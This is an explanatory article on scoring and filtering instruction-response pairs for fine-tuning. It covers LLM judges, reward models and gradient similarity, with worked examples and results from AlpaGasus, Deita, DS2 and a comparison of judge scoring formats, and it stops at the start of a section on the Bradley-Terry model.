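# Scoring instruction-response pairs with LLM judges, reward models and gradient similarity

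## Instruction-response pairs and three meanings of quality

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user who types "What is the capital of France?" may get back more questions about capitals. Developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on instruction-response pairs, each consisting of a request and the answer the model should learn to give. This further training is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning, among other names.

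Developers often have more pairs than they want to train on. Some come from people, some from older datasets, and many from other language models. The responses range from excellent to wrong, so developers score the pairs and keep the ones that score well.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an instruction-response pair or to decide which of two responses is better. A reward model returns a single number for each pair. Developers train it on preferences or ratings so that the responses people preferred get higher numbers. Gradient similarity compares the change a pair would make to the model with the change that would improve the model on a target set, a few examples of the ability the developer wants. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) turned this comparison into a workable method for instruction data.

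### What one pair does to a model

Software first joins the instruction and the response into one sequence of tokens, with markers for where each begins. The model then assigns a probability to every token of the response, given the instruction and the response tokens before it. The loss measures how far those probabilities fall short of certainty:

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

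In this formula, x is the instruction, y is the response, n is the number of tokens in the response, and θ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If the model gives the token "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Xia and colleagues average the loss over the tokens, as shown here. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of data selection, uses a sum instead, which gives long responses more weight.

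The instruction supplies context, but developers normally mask its tokens out of the loss. Lambert explains that they do this so the model learns to respond rather than to predict what users will type. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes a variant called *instruction modelling*, which trains on both the instruction and the response.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step the other way:

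$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla \ell(x, y; \theta)$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The optimizers that developers use in practice adjust this step further, but they start from the gradient. Its size depends on what the model can already do. Just before the model produces probabilities it produces a raw score for each possible token, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the right token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. At p = 0.9 the derivative is −0.1, and at p = 0.01 it is −0.99. A response that the model already finds likely hardly pulls on it.

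Changing every parameter takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. LoRA replaces a layer's d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the add-on matches full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets but falls behind once the data exceed its capacity. Data selection research often uses LoRA because a study may need dozens of training runs, and because LESS stores gradients, which are far smaller for an add-on than for a whole model.

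### Pool, budget and random selection

The pool is the full collection of candidate pairs, and the budget is the number or share of them that the developer may keep. Xia and colleagues had a pool of about 270,000 pairs and a budget of 5%. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, write the ideal choice as

$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| = B} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta_S; z)\right]$$

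In words, the goal is to find the set S of B pairs from the pool D that gives the lowest expected loss on fresh examples z of the target task, after a model has trained on S and ended up with parameters θ_S. Trying every possible set is feasible when choosing two pairs out of five, which takes ten training runs, but impossible when choosing 5% of 270,000 pairs, where the number of runs has more than 23,000 digits. Scores are a way to choose pairs without this search.

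A budget can also be set in tokens. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) do this in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, reasoning that tokens determine the cost of training. The choice matters whenever a score favours long responses. A thousand long pairs cost more to train on than a thousand short ones and contain more to learn from, so comparing equal numbers of pairs would make the score look better than it is.

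Random selection fills the budget by drawing pairs at random, and it is the baseline that every scoring method has to beat. It takes almost no computation and keeps the pool's mixture of subjects and styles roughly intact, which a ranking may not. Since a single draw can be lucky, Nayak and colleagues draw three times, train one model on each draw and report the average.

### Three things called quality

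Papers on data selection use the word "quality" loosely, and at least three different things go under it.

Answer merit is how well the response answers its instruction, judged on its own. Qin and colleagues define quality in roughly this sense, as a clear instruction with a correct, coherent and pertinent response. A careful reader could grade merit without knowing which model will train on the pair.

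Training value is how much training on the pair improves a given model on a given measure. Readers cannot determine it from the text alone because it also depends on the model and the measure. To study it, Necula and colleagues sort pairs by a simple property such as length, cut the sorted list into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, train a separate model on each part and compare the results. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for preparing training data, also uses "quality" to mean usefulness in training, and explicitly not surface properties of the text.

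Relevance is how closely a pair bears on the ability the developer wants, which the target set represents. Lambert advises that the best prompts resemble the tasks of interest. A relevant pair can still teach the model nothing, so relevance is different from training value, though the two are easy to confuse.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer wants a small model to get better at arithmetic word problems in English. The model can name capital cities but tends to answer word problems without working through them. The developer has five pairs and can select only two. Training value in the table means the percentage points gained on a test of English word problems after training on that pair alone. All the numbers are invented, and the gains are far larger than any one pair would produce.

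| Pair | Instruction | Response | Answer merit (out of 5) | Relevance | Training value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. | 4 | low | 0 |
| Padded | Why does the Moon have phases? | Four friendly paragraphs which blame the Earth's shadow (the real cause is our changing view of the Moon's sunlit half) | 2 | low | 0 |
| Worked | Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve cost? | Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2, and 4 × 2 = 8. They cost £8. | 5 | high | 4 |
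| Copy | The same as the worked pair | The same as the worked pair | 5 | high | 4 |
| Spanish | Un tren recorre 60 km por hora. ¿Cuánto recorre en tres horas? (A train covers 60 km an hour. How far does it go in three hours?) | Recorre 60 km cada hora, y 3 × 60 = 180. Recorre 180 km. | 5 | high | 3 |

### Where the three come apart

A perfect answer adds little as training data if the model could already give it. The terse pair is nearly such a case. The model would have said Canberra anyway, so training on the pair changes next to nothing, even on a test of capital cities. The experiments in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) are consistent with this. Fine-tuning raised a judge's scores by 0.32 to 0.66 on tasks in documentation, support and security, but barely changed them on a leasing task where the base model already did well.

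But "could already give" is ambiguous. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept only the maths problems that a base model had answered correctly at least seven times out of eight, which left 444 problems for one model and 643 for a larger one. Training on worked solutions to these problems improved the models on other maths tests about as much as training on solutions to 3,000 randomly drawn problems. The models could already reach the final answers, and the paper's interpretation is that they learned a way of setting out long reasoning. A pair may therefore teach a model no new facts and still be useful for training because of how the response proceeds.

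There is strong evidence that a flawed answer can teach a missing skill. Yu and colleagues had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, which gave 22,222 solutions with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. They then trained some models only on the right solutions and others only on the wrong ones. On maths tests, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right solutions, and 94.7% of their improvement over the base model. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on incorrect reasoning rose from 30.71% to 43.77% on average. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports cases where training on model-written solutions with wrong final answers helped more than training on correct solutions written by humans. It attributes this to the model-written text being closer to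 what the model being trained would produce itself.

I would not conclude from this that errors are harmless, and neither do the results.

In another run of the weak-supervision experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 53.53% after training on correct reasoning and 50.28% after training on incorrect reasoning. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), which used reading-comprehension questions, training on incorrect reasoning alone did significantly worse than training on correct reasoning. These studies label a whole solution by its final answer, so a long derivation with one slip may be labeled wrong even though most of its steps are sound. Reasoning about a reading-comprehension question leaves less room for sound steps around an error, which may be why the results differ. The padded pair in the invented pool has no sound steps, because its whole explanation is wrong.

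A good answer in the wrong domain has merit but lacks relevance. Even if the terse pair's fact about Canberra were new to the model, training on it would not improve the model's arithmetic. Training in one domain can also reduce performance in another. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, one 8-billion-parameter model trained on customer-support data, and its accuracy on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 0.73 after two passes through the data to 0.34 after eight. A pair therefore has a separate training value for each ability measured, though it has only one answer merit. Pairs can also share a domain without looking alike. The Spanish pair looks nothing like a target set of English word problems, but its response multiplies a rate by a quantity, as the worked pair's does.

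The second copy of a useful pair is the awkward case, because nothing about the pair itself is wrong. The copy has the same merit, the same relevance and, taken alone, the same training value as the original. Only the company it keeps makes it less useful. Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, give a notation for this. Let u(S) be the improvement from training on a set S, and let vᵢ be the improvement from pair i alone. The interaction of two pairs is then

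$$\varphi_{ij} = u(\{i, j\}) - v_i - v_j$$

A negative interaction means that the pairs partly substitute for each other, and a positive one that they complement each other. Suppose training on the worked pair and its copy together gains 5 points. Their interaction is then 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. Suppose also that no other two pairs in the pool interact, so the worked pair and the Spanish pair together gain 7. A developer who knew the exact value of training on each pair alone, and took the top two, would pick the worked pair and its copy and gain 5 points. Random selection would gain 4.1 on average over the ten possible choices, and the best choice would gain 7.

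How much a real repeat is worth depends on the setting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes scaling laws in which n examples count as nδ fresh ones on their second showing and nδ² on their third, with δ below 1. Under these laws, even endless repetition is never worth more than n/(1 − δ) fresh examples. In the paper's own experiments, too many repeats raised the loss. By contrast, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of training updates on long reasoning data, models did better with fewer examples and more repeats. That experiment repeated a whole set evenly, though, which is different from giving one pair two places in the budget.

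### The argument for selecting by score

The case for filling the budget with the pairs that a judge or a reward model scores highest needs four premises:

1. The score tracks answer merit.
2. Answer merit tracks training value.
3. The values of single pairs add up over a set.
4. The gain over random selection exceeds the cost of scoring.

Tracking need not be perfect, because the score only has to put the right pairs above the cut-off, and the order within the chosen set doesn't matter. But loose tracking at both steps is not enough. If score and merit correlate at 0.7, and merit and training value also correlate at 0.7, the correlation between score and training value can lie anywhere from about −0.02 to 1. A judge might be good at recognising exactly the parts of merit, such as polish, that make no difference to training.

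A developer can check whether a score tracks merit by comparing the scores with careful human grades, but needs training runs to determine whether merit tracks training value.

The additive premise is easy to overlook because sorting pairs by score implies it without stating it. Qin and colleagues write the usual greedy rule as choosing the set with the highest sum of individual scores, and that sum has no term for interactions between pairs. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) criticizes both judge-based filters and LESS for this omission.

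Because scoring takes computing time, the fair comparison is with a developer who skips it and uses that time to train on more randomly chosen pairs.

Gradient similarity replaces the two premises about merit with the premise that a pair's gradient match with the target set tracks its training value. It still assumes that the values of pairs add up and that the gain exceeds the cost. Xia and colleagues acknowledge the additive assumption and note that two duplicates would score equally highly. The method does not assess merit, so a wrong answer can score well if its gradient matches the target set's. The premise about gradients also depends on how the developer measures training value. The match estimates how much a pair would lower the loss on the target set, but developers mostly care about accuracy, and Xia and colleagues warn that a lower loss does not always bring higher accuracy.

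## Scoring pairs with an LLM judge

To grade a pool of instruction-response pairs with a language model, a developer first writes a rubric describing a good response and picks a scale. For each pair, software sends the judge a prompt containing the rubric, the instruction and the response, then reads the score from the reply. Once every pair has a score, the software keeps either the pairs above a threshold or the highest-scoring pairs that fit the budget.

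The prompt can be short. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) show the judge one instruction and one response, tell it to consider helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity, and ask only for a rating from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). They change the last line of the prompt to get a score from 0 to 100 or a single word, ACCEPT or REJECT, instead.

If pairs are selected by a score threshold, the size of the training set depends on how high the judge tends to score. A fixed budget avoids this but requires a rule for pairs that tie at the cut-off, and the software usually picks among them at random.

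### One response, two responses or a reference answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use a judge. In one of them, single grading, the judge scores one response at a time. This suits data selection because it takes one call per pair and allows the whole pool to be ranked in a single list. However, the scores may miss small differences between responses, and they may shift when the developer changes the judge.

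In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, so 4 responses make 6 comparisons and 100 make 4,950. Developers also can't use a comparison to tell whether the better answer to one question beats the better answer to another. Gondara and colleagues note that the winner among weak responses can score as high as the winner among strong ones.

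In reference-guided grading, the judge also sees an answer that the developer trusts. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 two models' answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it reasoned first, and in 3 when it had a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems on its own, but the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. References are hard to find for data selection, and a developer who had a trusted answer to every instruction could simply train on those answers. One alternative is to have the judge solve the problem before it sees the response.

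Pairwise comparison is prone to position bias, the judge's tendency to favour the response in a particular position. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question and had models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. These are old models, and the answers were sometimes so alike that people could not have chosen between them either. The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and count a win only if the same response wins both times.

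### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

Before a judge writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every rating it could write. The reply normally shows only the most likely one. The G-Eval method, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), uses all of them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} s \, P(s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} P(s)}$$

where P(s) is the probability of the rating s. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has an example on a 0–100 scale. If the judge puts 60% on "30" and 40% on "40", the averaged score is 34, whereas the judge's most likely reply would be 30.

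*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average of a judge's rating distribution with its most likely rating, on questions where people had chosen the better of two responses. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of its advantage came from ties in the most likely rating. On a nine-point scale, a small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, gave both responses the same most likely rating 35% of the time on one benchmark. In those ties, the better response had the higher average 69% of the time.

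Letting the judge reason before scoring can undo some of the benefit of averaging. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning concentrates the probabilities on one rating, and when they averaged the scores, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning helped on maths, but they tested only ten questions. Averaging also requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

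### The five-pair pool under a rubric

The table below shows how a sensible judge might score the five pairs from the invented pool. The last row gives the average gain on the word-problem test, in percentage points, from filling the two places with the highest-scoring pairs and breaking ties at random.

| Pair | Accuracy only (0–5) | Helpfulness, correctness, completeness, clarity (1–5) | ACCEPT or REJECT |
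|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 5 | 4 | ACCEPT |
| Padded | 1 | 2 | REJECT |
| Worked | 5 | 5 | ACCEPT |
| Copy | 5 | 5 | ACCEPT |
| Spanish | 5 | 5 | ACCEPT |
| **Average gain from two pairs** | **5.0** | **6.3** | **5.0** |

All three do better than random selection, which gains 4.1 points, because they exclude the padded pair. Many judges favour long responses, so a real judge might score that pair higher. The accuracy rubric doesn't penalise the terse response "Canberra", so four pairs tie and the terse one is often selected. The broader rubric leaves three pairs at the top, and two of the three ways to choose among them gain 7 points.

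The judge is also lucky here. It knows nothing of the target set, and the pool's best answers just happen to be about arithmetic.

Finer scores would not necessarily help, because a more precise judge can select duplicates more reliably. If the averaged scores are 4.9 for the worked pair and its copy and 4.8 for the Spanish pair, the two identical pairs fill both places and the gain falls to 5 points.

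### AlpaGasus

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to filter instruction data this way. It started from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 pairs whose responses came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, but it wrote the score before the explanation, so the explanation could not have informed the score.

AlpaGasus set the threshold at 4.5 after examining the distribution of scores, which left 9,229 pairs, or 17.75% of the dataset. A threshold of 4.0 keeps about 39,000 pairs. Because ChatGPT scored in half-point steps, the roughly 30,000 additional pairs, more than half of Alpaca, all scored exactly 4.0. The model trained on the 39,000 pairs did better than the one trained on all of Alpaca on two of the four test sets and no better on the other two.

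Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models (Meta's open-weight models) with 7 and 13 billion parameters separately on the selected pairs, about 9,000 random pairs and all of Alpaca. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 730 questions from four test sets, with the answers shown in both orders. It preferred the models trained on the selected pairs, called AlpaGasus, to those trained on random pairs or all of Alpaca. Three people also compared the larger AlpaGasus with the model trained on all of Alpaca, on 160 questions. AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

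This is decent evidence that most of Alpaca was unnecessary. The evidence that selecting examples by ChatGPT's scores works better than selecting them at random is weaker. The human raters never compared AlpaGasus with the random baseline, and GPT-4 comes from the same company as ChatGPT, so the two may favor similar responses. On four standard benchmarks, the smaller AlpaGasus beat its random counterpart by 0.15 to 1.87 points. Its 0.61-point lead on the coding test HumanEval amounts to one problem out of 164. Training on the full dataset still gave the best results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

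The filter also changed the mixture of subjects. It kept 85 of the 718 pairs that mentioned one of four programming languages, a loss of 88% compared with 82% overall. Chen and colleagues blame this loss for AlpaGasus's weaker coding.

In the published examples, "George Washington" earned a 5 as the answer to who was the first American president. A list of non-alcoholic drinks that included milkshakes twice earned a 4.5, which was enough to be kept in the dataset. But a correct definition of a bicameral legislature, from a second dataset with the same threshold, got a 4. ChatGPT had been asked about accuracy but marked the definition down for lacking further information or examples.

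### Deita

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) could not reproduce the success of direct grading. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 6,000 pairs at a time and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the model's answers out of ten. They used one pool of fairly good data and one of poorer data. Grading everything with ChatGPT was too expensive, so they had it grade only 50,000 pairs from each pool.

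| Selection by | Better pool | Poorer pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's direct score for the response | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Length of the response | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Deita's quality scorer, 50,000 pairs | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Deita's quality scorer, whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Direct grading did worse than random selection in both pools. Liu and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar scores when it grades them one at a time.

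Their method, Deita, spreads the scores out. They took 2,000 pairs from Alpaca and had ChatGPT rewrite each response five times, making it more helpful, deeper or more detailed each time. They then had ChatGPT rank and score all six versions in one prompt, because small differences are easier to detect side by side. They used the scores to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that predicts the quality of any pair and is small enough to run on the whole pool. They built a second scorer for instruction complexity in the same way.

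The table gives some reasons for caution about the quality scorer. When it was limited to the same 50,000 pairs as ChatGPT, it beat random selection by only 0.01 in the better pool. In the poorer pool, choosing the longest responses scored 5.65, almost as well as using the scorer on the whole pool (5.67). ChatGPT's rewrites added detail, so the scorer may partly have learned to recognise length.

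The complete method multiplies the two scores, sorts the pool and works down the list. It adds a pair only if the pair's embedding (a language model's internal representation of the text) is not too similar to that of any pair already chosen, using a cut-off of 0.9. This measure is labelled a distance in the published rule, but the rule removes near-copies only if the measure is a similarity. In the invented pool, this step would reject the copy and leave a place for the Spanish pair.

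With 6,000 pairs from the better pool, the complete method scored 6.46, against 5.84 for random selection. Part of the gain came from the diversity step, which in a separate test raised the score from 5.82 to 6.17 in the better pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 in the poorer one.

### Correcting the scores with DS2

Deita uses ChatGPT's labels without correcting them. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) try to correct the judge's mistakes. In one of their examples, the judge gave a 5 to a response that denied Donald Trump had been shot in 2024, while a human gave it a 1.

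Their method, DS2, describes the judge's errors with a score transition matrix:

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{judge gives } j \mid \text{true score is } i)$$

With scores from 0 to 5, the matrix is six by six. A perfect judge's matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The true scores are unknown, so DS2 estimates the matrix by comparing the ratings of similar pairs. It assumes that each pair has the same true score as the two pairs with the most similar embeddings. If the judge never erred, all three would get the same rating. DS2 counts how often each pattern of agreement and disagreement occurs across the pool, and uses these counts to solve for both the matrix and the distribution of true scores.

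The matrix gives the number of mistakes but does not identify them. For each rating i, DS2 estimates how many of the Nᵢ pairs with that rating have a different true score:

$$N_i \left(1 - \frac{T_{ii} \, P(\text{true score} = i)}{P(\text{rating} = i)}\right)$$

Suppose 800 of 10,000 pairs deserve a 5, and the judge gives a 5 to 75% of them. If it gives 1,000 pairs a 5 in total, 600 of those ratings are right and 400 are wrong. DS2 picks the 400 pairs whose ratings agree least with their neighbours' and gives them the score that their neighbours' ratings imply. Since 3 is often the most common rating, this tends to lower good pairs to 3, so DS2 also limits low-confidence corrections. Finally, it sorts the pool by corrected score and breaks ties by putting the pairs with the most unusual embeddings first.

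The assumption about neighbours is unreliable. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have similar embeddings, but only the first is true. Pang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that their ratings also cover rarity and informativeness, and that averaging over the whole pool reduces the effect of exceptions.

The DS2 paper tests the method by using it to choose 10,000 pairs from a pool of 300,000 and training Llama-3.1-8B on them. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks. Random selection scored 57.4, and the full pool scored 57.7.

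| Judge | AlpaGasus | Deita | DS2 without correction | DS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 56.6 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

The correction adds between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Even without it, DS2 scored well above AlpaGasus, probably because it favours unusual pairs when scores tie. These are averages, and the results varied widely between benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, more than half of DS2's total lead over random selection came from TruthfulQA, where it scored 50.3 against 39.1. Random selection did better on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

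### A billion pairs

Judges now filter far larger collections. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned web documents into more than a billion instruction-response pairs. Its software matches each document to templates made from about 18 million real user queries, fills in the templates and takes most of each answer directly from the document. Flow Judge, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, then rates every pair from 1 (irrelevant or off-topic) to 5, and the software keeps those rated at least 4. The judge catches badly filled templates and answers that the document doesn't support, which is easier than ranking good answers.

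Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on these pairs, with and without the judging step. With about 300 billion training tokens, judging raised the score on MT-Bench-101 from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 10, and an outside judge preferred the filtered model's answers 61.4% of the time. Accuracy on MixEval, which draws on academic benchmarks, fell from 33.3% to 33.0%. With about 23 billion tokens, MixEval accuracy rose from 30.1% to 31.7%, but the filtered model won only 46.5% of the direct comparisons. Patel and colleagues conclude that judging helps overall, which seems fair for the larger dataset but is less clear for the smaller one.

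### Five formats for the same judgment

These projects all chose a scale without testing the alternatives on the same data. In October 2026, Gondara and colleagues published an experiment that varied only the scoring format. They took 4,000 prompts and their 15,406 candidate responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several models' responses to each prompt. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-30B-A3B) scored every candidate in five formats.

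Three of the formats grade one response at a time, on the scales ACCEPT/REJECT, 1–5 and 0–100. The other two compare two responses and have five possible verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better". In the anchored format, the judge compares each candidate with one fixed response to the same prompt. In the tournament, it compares every pair of responses to a prompt once, and a candidate's score is its average chance of winning.

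The table shows the range across the three judges. The last column gives the share of prompts for which the judge's top choice was also a top choice in GPT-4's earlier ratings. Random picking would score 36%.

| Format | Equally used levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEPT or REJECT | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
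| 0–100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Anchored | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

A 0–100 scale offers 101 scores, but the judges used only 33 to 37 of them, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. Four scores (85, 75, 65 and 45) made up 70% of DeepSeek's. To measure how much of a scale a judge really uses, Gondara and colleagues compute

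$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where pᵢ is the share of responses that get score i. The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen responses get the same score. Ten scores used equally often give a D₂ of 10. Three scores used 50%, 25% and 25% of the time give 2.7. On the 0–100 scale, D₂ was between 7.0 and 9.9. A related measure based on entropy, which counts rare scores more heavily, gave 9.1 to 12.4. So the scale is worth 7 to 12 equally used levels, or two to three times as many as a 1–5 scale.

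Ties are common under ACCEPT or REJECT because most prompts have four responses, and first place is untied only if the judge accepts exactly one. If the judge accepted each response with a probability of one half, this would happen 4 times in 16, leaving a tie for 75% of prompts. The judges' actual tie rates were close to that, so for most prompts the response that enters the training set is chosen at random.

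The judges in this experiment always gave their single most likely reply. Gondara and colleagues point out that averaging over the probabilities of the possible replies would turn even ACCEPT or REJECT into a nearly continuous score. The ties therefore come from the combination of the reply format and using only the most likely reply.

### How Kendall's tau-b hides ties

A common way to check a judge is to compare its ranking with a trusted one using Kendall's tau. Let C be the number of pairs of responses that both rankings put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and n₀ the total. Two versions of the measure treat ties differently:

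$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n_0} \qquad \tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}}$$

Here n₁ is the number of pairs that the judge ties and n₂ the number that the trusted ranking ties.

Take three responses that the trusted ranking orders a, b, c, from best to worst. The judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Of the three pairs, it orders a–c and b–c correctly and ties a–b, so C = 2, D = 0, n₀ = 3, n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 0. This gives

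$$\tau_a = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67 \qquad \tau_b = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \times 3}} \approx 0.82$$

Tau-b looks better because the tie shrinks its denominator. But a developer who wants the best response has to pick between a and b at random and gets a only half the time.

The same thing happened in the experiment. With DeepSeek as the judge, a developer who relied on tau-b would have chosen ACCEPT or REJECT, the format that leaves the most to chance. It had the highest tau-b of the five formats, 0.548, compared with 0.515 for the 0–100 scale. But it had the lowest tau-a, 0.222, while the 0–100 scale had the highest, 0.384. The 0–100 scale also found GPT-4's top choice more often, 61% of the time compared with 51%.

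### Separating preference from position

The tournament has the finest scores in the table and rather poor agreement with GPT-4. Position bias is at least part of the reason, and Gondara and colleagues measured it by swapping the order of the responses. They turn each verdict into a number from +2 (A much better) to −2 (B much better). A real preference for the candidate changes sign when the candidate moves from place A to place B, and a preference for place A does not. If q is the preference for the candidate and b the bias towards place A, then

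$$v_{\text{first}} = q + b \qquad v_{\text{second}} = -q + b$$

and so

$$q = \frac{v_{\text{first}} - v_{\text{second}}}{2} \qquad b = \frac{v_{\text{first}} + v_{\text{second}}}{2}$$

If the judge gives +1 when the candidate is in place A and −1 when it is in place B, then q = 1 and b = 0, and the verdict depends only on the judge's preference. If the judge gives +1 both times, then q = 0 and b = 1, and the verdict depends only on position.

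For 500 candidates, DeepSeek and Qwen both leaned towards place B, with an average bias of −0.33 each, while Nemotron leaned strongly towards place A, with an average bias of +0.89. The anchored format also provided a check on the judges, because the fixed response was one of the candidates and they sometimes had to compare it with itself. DeepSeek called a tie in 96% of these comparisons, Qwen in nearly all of them, and Nemotron in only 42%.

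In the tournament, the response listed first for a prompt always appeared in position A, and the one listed last always appeared in position B. The order had almost nothing to do with quality, but among prompts with four responses, DeepSeek chose the last one 45% of the time and Nemotron chose the first one 68% of the time, compared with the 25% expected without bias. Running each comparison in both orders would balance this out but double the number of calls.

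### Training on the chosen pairs

Gondara and colleagues then used DeepSeek's scores to build training sets. For each prompt they kept the highest-scoring response, then selected the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They repeated this for all five formats and added two baselines, random selection and the longest responses. They trained Qwen3-4B three times for each combination of method and percentage and three times on the full pool, producing 66 models. Each model answered 300 new prompts. Four other judges compared each answer with the best existing response, in both orders.

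Data selected by judge scores beat randomly selected data at the larger budgets. At 50%, the 1–5, 0–100 and anchored formats won under all four evaluating judges, and the 1–5 format led by 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. At 25%, the 1–5 and 0–100 formats won under three judges. At 10%, no format had a statistically clear lead over random selection under more than two judges. Adjusting for answer length and formatting, such as headings and lists, changed the leads by less than 2 points.

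No format clearly beat another under more than one judge. The ACCEPT or REJECT format did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3 to 5 points, so smaller ones may exist.

The similar results came from largely different data. At the 10% budget, two formats typically shared about 16 of their 400 pairs, compared with about 10 for two random selections. Under ACCEPT or REJECT, far more than 400 prompts had an accepted response, so chance largely decided which ones were selected. Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections from this pool are good enough to beat a random one. DeepSeek chose all the training data, so it is unknown whether a judge as swayed by position as Nemotron would have produced worse models.

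## Scoring pairs with a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on the dataset of the same name, describes adding such a layer to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The layer converts the model's internal representation of the response's last token into a score. By that token, the model has processed the whole instruction and response. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this representation is 4,096 numbers long, so the simplest scoring layer needs only 4,096 weights.

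The reward model produces the score in one pass, without generating any text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones usually handle unfamiliar data better. The scores can take almost any value, so exact ties are much rarer than with a judge's 1–5 ratings.

### Training on preferences

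The usual training data are comparisons. For each instruction, or prompt, a person or another model looks at two responses and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that the first response is preferred:

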